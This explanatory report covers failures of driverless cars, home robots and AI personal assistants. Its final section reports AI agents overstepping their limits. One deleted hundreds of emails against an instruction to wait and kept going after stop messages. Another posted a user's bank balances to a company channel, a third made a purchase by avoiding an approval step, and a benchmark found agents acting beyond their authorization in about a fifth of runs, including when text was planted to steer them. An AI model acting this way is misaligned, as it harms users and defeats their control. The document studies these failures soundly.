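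Waymo selects events by how well its cars drove, using a program called the Critic to flag poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better responses to the same events, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation before release. This works only for mistakes that the Critic detects. If the Critic misinterpreted a gesture in the same way as the driving software, it would rate a bad response as good.

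Generated scenarios can cover events that a fleet has never encountered. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates interactive three-dimensional scenes. The World Model produces matching camera and lidar data for events as rare as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Tesla's equivalent generates video for all eight cameras, and its engineers can add a new hazard to a recorded drive. In both systems, the scene responds to the car's actions, whereas the traffic in a plain recording moves the same way whatever the car does.

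For the closed lane, an engineer could generate the same street at dusk, with the worker in a dark coat, with fallen cones, or with a car ahead that ignores the worker. The last version would break the spurious link between the car ahead moving and permission to move. The engineer should also generate scenes with an open lane and cones stacked on a parked lorry, or the software may learn to stop for every cone.

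Generated scenes contain errors. In Elluswamy's demonstration, Tesla recreated a drive in which the car had passed too close to a pedestrian with a dog, but the recreation left out a stop sign. He called this unimportant because the test concerned the pedestrian, which is fair, but the same omission would spoil a test of junctions. A generator that draws the worker's gestures wrongly could teach the car to misread real ones. Developers therefore need real examples to check the generated ones against. How far generated scenes can count as proof of safety is a separate question.

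### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

However much training data a developer collects, some scenes will resemble none of it. A neural network's stated confidence is a poor warning, because a network can give a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training. Developers can use other signs:

- The car can compare its internal representation of the scene with those from training and measure how far away the nearest ones are.
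- It can run several separately trained networks, which tend to agree on familiar scenes and disagree on strange ones.
- It can predict the next second of traffic and check the prediction against what happens. If every car ahead drives across the centre line, something has changed the rules of the road.

Many unfamiliar sights, such as strange costumes and advertisements, are harmless, and a car that stopped for all of them would be impractical, especially at Halloween. Familiar objects can also form a dangerous scene. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire beside a clear lane, where the car should turn round or take another route even though it could drive past. The car should therefore respond more cautiously as the uncertainty and the possible harm increase. It can first slow down and leave more room, which delays the trip by a few seconds, and then ask for help or look for a place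 to stop if it still can't interpret the scene.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

A driverless car that can't continue must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is as unlikely as the circumstances allow. Stopping in a traffic lane may be the best option left after a severe fault, but it is a poor choice for a car that can still steer.

The danger of stopping in a lane depends mainly on the speed of the traffic behind. Suppose a taxi has stopped in a freeway lane, and a van hides it from the next driver. The van swerves away and reveals the taxi 45 m ahead. The driver is travelling at 30 m/s, takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car is 15 m from the taxi when braking starts, and hits it at about 26 m/s, or 59 mph. On a street where traffic moves at 10 m/s, the same driver would stop in about 17 m.

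A taxi on a freeway should therefore try to keep moving, slowly if necessary, until it reaches a shoulder or an exit, and its backup systems have to last that long. The main computer can continually send the backup an up-to-date path to a safe stopping place, which the backup can follow if the main computer fails without warning. If a tyre has burst or all the sensors have failed, driving another kilometre may be worse than stopping at once, so the car needs a rule for choosing between them.

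At the roadworks, where the taxi stops matters more than its speed. If it stops before the cones, it delays a few drivers. If it stops halfway along the oncoming lane, it blocks traffic in both directions, perhaps including an ambulance. If it pulls in between the cones, it enters the space where people are working. The taxi should therefore resolve any uncertainty before it enters the oncoming lane, even if that means waiting for the worker to wave a second time.

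A car may also need to stop where it is and move later. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car stopped in its lane after colliding with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. A remote worker called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb. Waiting was reasonable on a street with slow traffic, and it avoided the Cruise taxi's mistake of moving straight after a collision.

### Remote assistance

Remote workers mostly answer questions from the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's staff respond to requests from the car, which can reject their advice, and that they don't watch cars continuously. About 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, even if nobody was ever idle, so they could not have driven the cars for much of the distance. How often the cars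 request help remains unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned in 2026 refused to disclose it.

Delay is one reason to have remote staff advise a car rather than drive it. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. On the slower connection, a message and its answer would take half a second, during which a car moving at 20 m/s would travel 10 m, and the person would also need time to think. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for advice. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds, which is tolerable on an empty street but not beside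 a worker. Waymo's staff can at most prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, and the company told Congress that they had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

Remote advice can still lead a safely stopped car to move when it shouldn't. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB, the worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The companies had all assured Senator Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. Markey's office suggested the worker may have been looking at outdated images, but the cause is not yet known.

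As in the Cruise crash, a needless wait would have done far less harm than a wrong move. A car should therefore stay put on one person's advice, but require more before acting on advice to move, such as a second worker's agreement or its own confirmation that the stop arms have folded. At the cones, the remote worker could confirm that the person waving is directing traffic, but the car would still have to check that the oncoming lane is empty.

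The connection may also fail when the car needs it. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over when they lose the connection, which requires a car to find a safe place and reach it without help. A taxi that could get past the cones only with a remote worker's guidance would need that guidance before it left its lane.

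## Building a home robot that works in homes it has not seen

Every household arranges its belongings differently, so a home robot has nothing comparable to the lanes, signs and traffic law that guide a driverless car on an unfamiliar street. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, from the robot manufacturer Figure, describes what makes a living room difficult: objects lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape when the robot handles them.

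Household objects also need different amounts of force. A grip that holds a heavy mug securely may crack a wine glass. Children and pets change the surroundings while the robot is working. A toddler may pull at the plate the robot is carrying, or a cat may lie down where it was about to step.

*π0.5* (2025), from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, calls generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Generalization here means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. The robot has to generalize both its movements, such as picking up an unfamiliar plate by the edge, and its understanding of the chore, such as knowing that dirty clothes go in a laundry basket and not on the bed.

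### Why robot vacuums manage

Robot vacuums are the most common home robots, and millions of them work in homes that their makers have never seen. They can do this because floors are mostly flat, the goal is the same in every home, and they can cover a floor without identifying most of what they meet. They are also light and slow, so they do little damage when they bump into a chair leg, and they can simply stop if they get stuck.

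Robot vacuums often get stuck when cables or socks jam their brushes, or when they wedge themselves under low sofas. Many models detect stairs by shining infrared light at the floor and measuring how much comes back. A black rug reflects so little that the robot may treat it as a drop and avoid it. Mistaking a real drop for floor would send the robot down the stairs, so manufacturers are right to accept some uncleaned rugs.

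In the most notorious failure, a robot vacuum doesn't recognise dog mess, drives through it and spreads it around the room, even though every part is working as designed. In 2021 iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, introduced a model with a camera and software trained to avoid solid pet waste, and promised to replace any that failed. Robot vacuums can also hurt people. In 2015 one in Changwon, South Korea, sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. Many Koreans sleep on the floor, so a designer could have foreseen this.

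Owners make a robot vacuum's job easier by picking up cables and socks before they start it, which takes a minute or two and is worth it for a clean floor. Preparing a room this way for a tidying robot would defeat the purpose, because it has to handle the objects that a vacuum avoids.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published the results of a test of Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls its humanoid robot, on three chores in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 140 trials of each chore. Figure ran the test itself, and its chief executive, Adcock (2026), said the company had rented the homes for it. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the scoring rules, which Figure set before the test. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, copies the counts from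 Figure's chart.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, within a minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded, with corners within an inch of each other, and put in a basket, within three minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
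| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth, within a minute per pillow and per side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the total without pretraining, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. There was no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to intervene for safety.

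Figure calls the test "zero-shot" because the homes and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure's engineers had already trained it on each chore elsewhere. They used a separate version of the network for each of the three chores, and each version stayed the same in all 30 homes.

Pretraining is general training that comes before training on a particular task. Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports the company's claim that more than 86,000 people a week contribute through a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, about 2,100 people would be filming at any moment.

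The comparison between the two columns is the strongest part of the test. Both networks had the same design, the same training on the chores and the same kinds of starting mess, and the evaluations were blind. Figure chose the homes, objects and rules, which may have made the chores easier than in an ordinary family's home, but those choices applied to both networks. The rise from 8% to 56% is therefore good evidence that watching people helped the robot cope with new homes.

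The 56% itself is less informative about how the robot would do elsewhere. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, says the 30 rented homes looked like well-lit show flats. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures had not yet been independently peer reviewed, and that a product would also have to be safe around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. A buyer would want to know how many of the 183 failures were safety interventions, because the total counts an unfolded towel the same as a near-fall.

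The robot's success rate on a long chore is lower than its success rate at each step. If errors were independent, a 62% chance of folding all four towels would imply about an 89% chance of folding each one, and a 40% chance of collecting all 14 toys would imply about a 94% chance of collecting each one. The robot probably did better on each toy than on each towel, even though it finished the tidying less often.

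Figure's rival Sunday Robotics reports that its ACT-2 system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, but 极客公园 points out that each trial involved a single garment. At that rate, the system would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. That is still far above Figure's 62%, but the two companies used different robots, fabrics and rules.

In response to Figure's results, Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, said that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, argued that the results proved that a robot trained by imitation does not generalize, because to him generalizing means working every time in a new place. 极客公园 suggests that general models such as GPT-6, which can try an unfamiliar task, observe the result and adjust, have raised people's expectations. Zhao is right that a robot this unreliable can't work unsupervised near fragile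 things. Ensslen's definition is too strict to be useful, because it doesn't distinguish a robot that succeeds in 56% of trials from one that succeeds in 8%.

Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained four networks, each on twice as much of Index as the last, and the error in predicting the next action fell with each doubling. Using only the smaller runs, it predicted the largest run's error to within 0.54% of the total observed change. But Figure has not shown that chore completion rises as regularly as prediction error falls, and a small mistake in predicting a finger's movement may break a glass or make no difference.

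### Other evidence on unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0.5, also cleaned kitchens and bedrooms it had not trained in. According to *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, an online analysis of the model, it was tested in three real homes, and its success was genuine but well short of working in arbitrary settings. The company also varied the number of training locations, and with about 100, the model performed nearly as well as one trained in the test location itself. This is encouraging for manufacturers, which can collect data in 100 homes but not in every customer's.

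Figure trains on videos of people first and adds robot data later, while Physical Intelligence starts with robot data and adds the videos during fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence found that its model represented human and robot actions in similar ways only when the earlier robot training was large and varied. Figure's Helix 2.5 suggests that extensive robot training isn't always needed first, but nobody has compared the two orders on the same robot.

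Simulators let researchers test many more chores. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by a team led from Stanford University, set 50 long household tasks in simulated homes and supplied 10,000 human demonstrations. The winning team, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, adapted π0.5 and scored 26%. That score includes partial credit, so the robot finished fewer than 26% of the chores. The BEHAVIOR entrants had to prepare for 50 chores and Figure prepared for three, so the results don't show that Helix 2.5 is twice as good.

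Perturbation tests, which change one condition at a time and measure how far performance falls, help explain such results. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of change to LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. Models that succeeded 95% of the time on the original tasks fell below 30% after modest changes to the camera's position or the robot's starting pose. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether, so this result is not evidence of robustness.

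*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found the same weakness by swapping the target object for an irrelevant one. Models still made the grasping movement they had learned. They had scored well on the original tasks largely by memorising movements, which worked because the objects were nearly always in the same places. RoboCasa365, a newer benchmark, makes memorising harder by spreading 365 tasks over 2,500 simulated kitchens.

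A manufacturer can run similar tests on a real table. It can raise the robot's head camera by five centimetres, start the robot half a metre to the left, or replace the white plates with glass ones. It should also ask the robot for the cups while leaving the plates in their usual place. If the robot collects the plates instead, it isn't following the instruction.

### Five kinds of failure and what to do about them

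A robot clearing a table might grip a wet glass too high on the rim. The main countermeasure to such errors is varied training data. *RDT2* describes a robot model whose developers collected over 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device, which is easier to take into many homes than a robot. The data has to vary in the right ways, since a thousand cups filmed from one angle would not prepare a robot for a different camera position.

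Touch helps too, because the robot's hand often hides an object from its head camera just before the grasp. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the hands, which let the robot pick out individual pills. A robot that can feel slipping can grip a glass lightly at first and tighten its grip only if the glass starts to slip.

Developers also need to teach the robot to deal with its own mistakes, however much data they collect. Demonstrations mostly show people doing a job properly. A robot that drifts slightly off course reaches a position that no demonstration covers, makes a worse error there and drifts further. If a person takes over at that point, the correction shows the robot what to do in that situation. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that training on such corrections and on the robot's own attempts had more than doubled the rate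 at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks.

Corrections are easier to collect in factories than in homes. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) says its factory robot, AIR, starts each job under a human operator's control and typically learns to do it alone within a month, with the operator still available for anything new. A factory robot may repeat one movement a thousand times in a shift, but a family clears its table only two or three times a day. Makers of home robots therefore need to pool corrections from many households, which means sending recordings out of people's homes.

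A robot can lose track of which steps it has finished. For example, a closed dishwasher looks the same whether or not the robot has put a detergent tablet in it, so a robot that acts only on the current camera image may add a second tablet or none. To avoid this, the BEHAVIOR winners had their system track which stage of the task it had reached. This record can be wrong, for example if someone takes a clean cup back out, so the robot should check the record whenever the result is visible.

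The robot must also notice when a step has failed so it can try again. In Figure's trials, the robot stepped back to reposition itself and walked around a bed to fix a fold. If each attempt at a grasp succeeds 80% of the time and attempts are independent, allowing a second attempt raises the chance of success to 96%. But if the robot fails because it can't see a glass, it will probably fail again, and each attempt may knock the glass over. A sensible rule would allow two attempts at a glass and five at a sock.

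A walking robot has to keep its balance while it reaches, carries and pushes to avoid falling. Figure trained a controller for this in simulation and on over 1,000 hours of human movement. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Learned balance can look very natural, but a walking robot's stability is harder to verify than that of a wheeled robot on a flat floor. Embodied AI gave AIR wheels to make it more stable.

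**Too much force.** A light arm does less damage than a heavy one at the same speed. A simple formula for the peak force when a moving arm hits a person is

F = v√(kμ), where μ = mM / (m + M).

Here v is the speed of impact, k is the stiffness of the contact, m is the effective mass of the arm and M is that of the body part. ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, uses this model. For an adult's chest, it sets M at 40 kg and k at 25,000 newtons per metre, and it allows a brief force of up to 280 newtons. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, moving at 1 metre per second, would hit the chest with about 300 newtons, which is above the limit. A 1 kg arm at the same speed would hit with about 156 newtons, and it could move at 1.8 metres per second before reaching the limit. Padding reduces the stiffness, and halving k cuts the force by 29%.

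AIR's motors sit in its torso and pull its arms by tendons, so the arms are light and give way on contact. 1X's NEO has tendon-driven hands, and SMARTmania reports that the robot weighs only 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit. These physical features keep working when the software fails, but a limit in the control program may not. Designers still need software limits, because a soft hand can hold a hot pan against someone's arm.

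The industrial limits are based on adult workers, so a home robot's designer can't adopt them unchanged for a home with a toddler, whose face is about level with a tabletop. ISO 13482, the service-robot standard discussed earlier, is a more relevant starting point. Soft arms also do little to make a fall less dangerous. If NEO toppled and its centre of mass dropped by 75 cm, it would release about 220 joules, roughly a hundred times the energy of a 4 kg arm moving at 1 metre per second.

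Some ordinary instructions are harmful in context. A robot told to "put everything on the table in the dishwasher" could ruin a phone left among the plates, and one told to "give the baby a grape" could cause choking. Better manipulation skills won't prevent these harms, because they can happen even when the robot carries out the instruction perfectly. A language model can check the instruction against the scene for possible harms before the robot moves.

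Google DeepMind researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark (2025), partly from hospital records of injuries, to test this kind of judgement. Their best combination of model and written rules agreed with people's judgements about 84% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a designer shouldn't rely on a language model alone to keep a robot from pouring boiling water near a child. A firm ban on handling hot liquids would work even when the model misjudges the scene.

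The check must also be able to stop the robot's movement. *LIBERO-Plus* found that some control models ignore the wording of instructions, so if the check only changes "all the items" to "all the items except the phone", the robot might still pick up the phone.

### How a robot can decide to ask

A home robot has to ask for help often enough to avoid mistakes like putting a phone in the dishwasher, but not so often that it becomes useless. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called KnowNo for choosing between acting and asking. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

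A language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot could act whenever the top probability exceeds some threshold, such as 80%, but the model's probabilities may be too high or too low. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from past cases in which people have supplied the right answer. It works as follows with 99 such cases and a target of at most 10% errors:

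1. For each case, the developer calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. If the model gave it 0.7, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the model found the correct action unlikely.
2. The developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every action with a probability of at least 0.15.
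4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

| Instruction | Probabilities | Actions kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | Plastic bowl 0.55, metal bowl 0.38, other 0.07 | Two | Asks which bowl |
| "Put the plates in the dishwasher" | Dirty plates on the table 0.94, plates on the shelf 0.04, other 0.02 | One | Loads the dirty plates |
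| "Put that away" | Five actions, each with 0.10 to 0.14, and several less likely ones | None | Asks what the person means |

The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99 earlier ones. If so, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so at least 90% of the time the correct action is among those the robot keeps. If people always answer the robot's questions correctly, it will choose a wrong action at most 10% of the time.

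That 10% is an average over many sets of calibration cases. Any one set of 99 might be unusually easy or hard, so the true rate at which the robot keeps the correct action will typically lie between about 83% and 95%. Errors may also concentrate in one kind of task. If a tenth of instructions involve glasses, the robot could get every one wrong and still meet the target. The guarantee doesn't cover execution either, so the robot may choose the right bowl and then drop it.

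A 10% error rate is far too high for anything dangerous, but 99 cases can't support a target below 1%. At 1%, the threshold is already the highest of the 99 scores. For any lower target, the formula needs a 100th score that doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every action and ask every time. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. Errors also add up over a chore, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences of actions when a task has several steps.

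The argument fails under distribution shift. Suppose the developer collected the 99 cases in tidy test kitchens, from adults who gave clear instructions. In a new home, a child asks for "the blue one" and the family keeps flour in an old detergent tub. If the correct action falls below the 0.15 threshold in 30% of situations there, the robot will leave it out in those situations. The robot might not ask for help either, because if the model gives 0.95 to a wrong action, the robot will keep only that action and carry it out.

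Collecting calibration cases in the new home would help, but answering 99 questions would annoy any owner, and the home would keep changing. A manufacturer can start with a stricter target than it needs and count how often owners correct the robot. If owners correct it more often than the target allows, the robot should go back to asking more questions.

### NEO and the people who operate it

When NEO can identify the right action but can't perform it, it relies on 1X's remote employees, in what the company calls Expert Mode. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported on 25 October that NEO was already on sale for $20,000 but still worked under the remote employees' control.

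1X intends NEO to work by itself most of the time. In the company's videos, the robot takes a mug from someone and carries it to the kitchen, and waters a plant. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, it can do only the most basic tasks alone, such as opening a door, and probably can't handle anything that takes longer than 30 seconds. Collecting 14 toys, one of the chores in Figure's test, would be far beyond that limit.

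Little evidence comes from outside 1X. SMARTmania describes an early trial by a journalist in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled all of these movements, so the trial tested the robot's body and remote controls rather than its artificial intelligence. Better software might move NEO more smoothly than an operator in a headset can, but the near-fall suggests that 1X has to improve more than the robot's intelligence.

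Deliveries don't yet fill this gap. 1X's order page promised the first US deliveries in 2026 and deliveries elsewhere from 2027. Market Business News rightly treats these dates as plans, not evidence that the robot is widely used in homes. Useful evidence would come from homes that 1X didn't choose, and would count the chores NEO finished alone, those that needed an operator and those it abandoned.

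Remote operators are also expensive. At two minutes per item, folding 20 pieces of laundry takes 40 minutes of an operator's time. If an operator costs $25 an hour, the $499 monthly subscription pays for about 20 hours of work, or 40 minutes a day, and leaves nothing for the robot. 1X therefore has a strong reason to use the operators' sessions to make NEO more autonomous.

One drawback of this help is that the owner loses some privacy. The operator sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and hears what is happening in the room. 1X has set some sensible limits. The owner has to schedule each session and then let the operator in by voice or phone, and lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. The company also promises to blur people in the video, but SMARTmania points out that this doesn't hide letters left on a table. Owners can instead operate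 the robot themselves through an app and a headset, which keeps the company's staff out but takes up the time the robot was supposed to save.

A home robot films the rooms it works in, unlike most of the cleaners and electricians some people compare it to. Those recordings can spread further than anyone intended. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that images from test versions of a Roomba, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up in online groups after iRobot sent them to contractors for labelling. The people in those homes had agreed to be recorded, but probably not to have the images shared online. Robots can also be hacked. In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and shouted insults through their speakers, and someone who hacked a humanoid could also control its hands.

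1X says NEO will work without data sharing, but its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers supply data so the robot can improve. Owners can accept that contract for themselves, but a visiting friend or a child's playmate hasn't agreed to it. The robot could record nothing by default when it detects a visitor, and show the owner each recording before uploading it. That would slow 1X's data collection, and the company would have to decide how much delay to accept.

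## How personal assistants fail

NEO's owner gives up some privacy in exchange for housework. Users of personal assistants make a similar exchange when they connect their email, calendars and bank accounts, because without that access the software can do little more than answer questions.

The first consumer assistants responded to voice commands. Apple bought one of them, Siri, in 2010, and Amazon and Google offered rivals. According to The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, these assistants were so slow and clunky that people found it easier to do the tasks themselves. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which could fill in web forms and place orders. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that Operator's successor that July, ChatGPT agent, could also connect to a user's Gmail.

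By late 2026 several companies offered agents that keep working after the user closes the app. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, since renamed Gemini Tasks. The startup Instinct offers an agent that people text, and SpaceXAI makes Grok Bot. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* reports that people downloaded Muse more than 10 million times in little over a month, and that about 40% of Instinct's users connect a credit card within three weeks. Grok Bot has been able to read users' bank, card and investment accounts since September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026).

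### An instruction lost in a summary

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own computers. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails without her approval. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to her Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

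The same workflow had worked for weeks on what Yue called a toy inbox. She believes it failed on her real inbox because of compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent compacts the older text into a summary. Yue thinks the summary left out her instruction to wait.

Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes 500. An inbox of 100 emails fills a quarter of the window, so the agent never has to compact its text. An inbox of 1,000 emails needs 500,000 tokens, so the agent has to compact twice. Weeks of success on the small inbox would not show how well the agent handles compaction.

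Losing an instruction that limits the agent is more dangerous than losing part of the task. If the summary had left out half the inbox, Yue would have received a short list of suggestions and might have wondered why. Without the instruction to wait, the summary would still have described a sensible job, so the agent would have had no sign that anything was missing. The Waymo car made a similar error when it moved off after a passing vehicle hid the police officer.

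This diagnosis rests on Yue's account and screenshots. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. If so, the agent may have had two conflicting instructions. Its later reply, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", doesn't show whether it still had Yue's instruction when it acted, because she had just repeated it.

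The agent then wrote a rule in its memory file to get explicit approval before acting. That may help the rule survive the next compaction, but the model may still disregard it. Whatever caused the deletions, the failure to stop was a separate fault. A stop command can't serve as an emergency stop if the model has to interpret it like any other message.

### Private data in the wrong channel

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a startup, used two Grok Bot agents. His "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and his "Chief of Staff" worked in his company's Slack workspace. In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint published in October 2026, Mac says an employee alerted him to a post in a team channel that showed his account balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring charges. The financial agent had read-only access, so it couldn't move money, but that setting didn't control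 where the information went.

Mint and Heute explain the failure differently. According to Mint, the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote that it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". In Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, the financial agent had no access to Slack but could exchange messages with the other agent, which chose the executives' channel because the report came from a "CFO". According to Heute, nobody had asked for the post, and other executives could read it for about two hours. Mac is the source for both accounts, and he also says the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

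The right fix depends on which version is correct. If the agent confused two names, it could show the user the channel and its members before posting. Such mix-ups are fairly common. When a mother in Texas had Muse organise a birthday party, it merged two invited children who shared a first name. But if Mac's agents passed the data between them, the problem was their combined permissions. One could read the accounts and the other could publish to colleagues, so a designer who checked each agent's permissions separately would have found nothing wrong.

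### A purchase that avoided the approval step

Annica Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked her Instinct agent to suggest alternatives from the same site. She told the Wall Street Journal that the agent sent her a link to approve its choice, and that she then received an email confirming the purchase even though she had never approved it. She couldn't cancel the order. She says Instinct requires approval for anything bought with a credit card, but the agent could bypass the link because it paid with store credit. Her account is the only source for both the events and the explanation.

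If Benning is right, Instinct's designers tied the check to a payment method, although users want to control spending. Gift cards, loyalty points and free trials that later start charging could all get past it. On another occasion, the agent booked her a restaurant table for an evening when she had other plans, and she faced a no-show fee of $50 a head until the restaurant agreed to waive it. A check on any commitment of the user's money should have caught both mistakes.

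Benning says her agent works perfectly 90% of the time. If a successful errand saves her 10 minutes, then by the break-even formula given earlier, using the agent without checking its work is worthwhile only when a failure loses her less than 90 minutes on average.

An agent can also do harm while taking a kind of action the user has approved. James Frakes, who sells vacant land in Los Angeles, let Muse send follow-up messages to buyers who had gone quiet, but told it to refer any offers or negotiations to him. One night it sent "$1" to a dozen people interested in properties that typically cost $20,000 to $100,000, according to Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*. Frakes had authorised the follow-ups, so a rule about which actions need approval would have let these messages through, even though "$1" could look like an offer to a buyer. Meta attributed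 a similar case to a "display error" that put the wrong characters in outgoing messages, and said it had resolved the issue.

### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep, which individual cases can't show. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond a user's instruction, rebuilt them with simulated accounts and files, and varied them to produce AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, shopping and healthcare. They ran every task once in each of 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. The configurations combined four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step.

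Each task has a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and one or more actions the agent is not authorised to take. In one task, the user lets the agent diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, but not post there. The run counts as unauthorised if the agent posts, even if it also finds the right fix and the post does no harm. A language model judges this from the full record of the run and the final state of the accounts and files. A person who labelled 100 runs without knowing the model's verdicts agreed with it on 97. The simulated environment doesn't block unauthorised actions, because the test measures what agents do when nothing prevents them.

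Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst. It was 19.1% in runs where the agent completed the task, so completing a task does not indicate that the agent did only what it was authorised to do. More reasoning effort barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. One version applied ordinary pressure, such as a vague request, a tempting item next to the one the user asked about, or a shortcut around a slower approved method. In the other, a third party had planted malicious text, such as a command or a forged approval. Agents exceeded their scope in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% of runs with malicious text.

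One possible reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands, while ordinary pressures look like part of the task. Hostile text could still be the greater danger, because the result measures how often agents fail, not how much harm they do. A vague request might lead an agent to archive a few extra emails, but an attacker chooses the action and can keep rewriting the text until it works. Assistants therefore still need defences against hostile text.

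Agents consulted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their scope in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others, and the association remained after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, because agents may ask more often when the limits of a task are easy to recognise, and they might have respected those limits anyway. The simulated user also made asking unusually effective, because it always replied and was instructed to refuse every action on the list. A real user may be asleep, or may approve a request without reading it.

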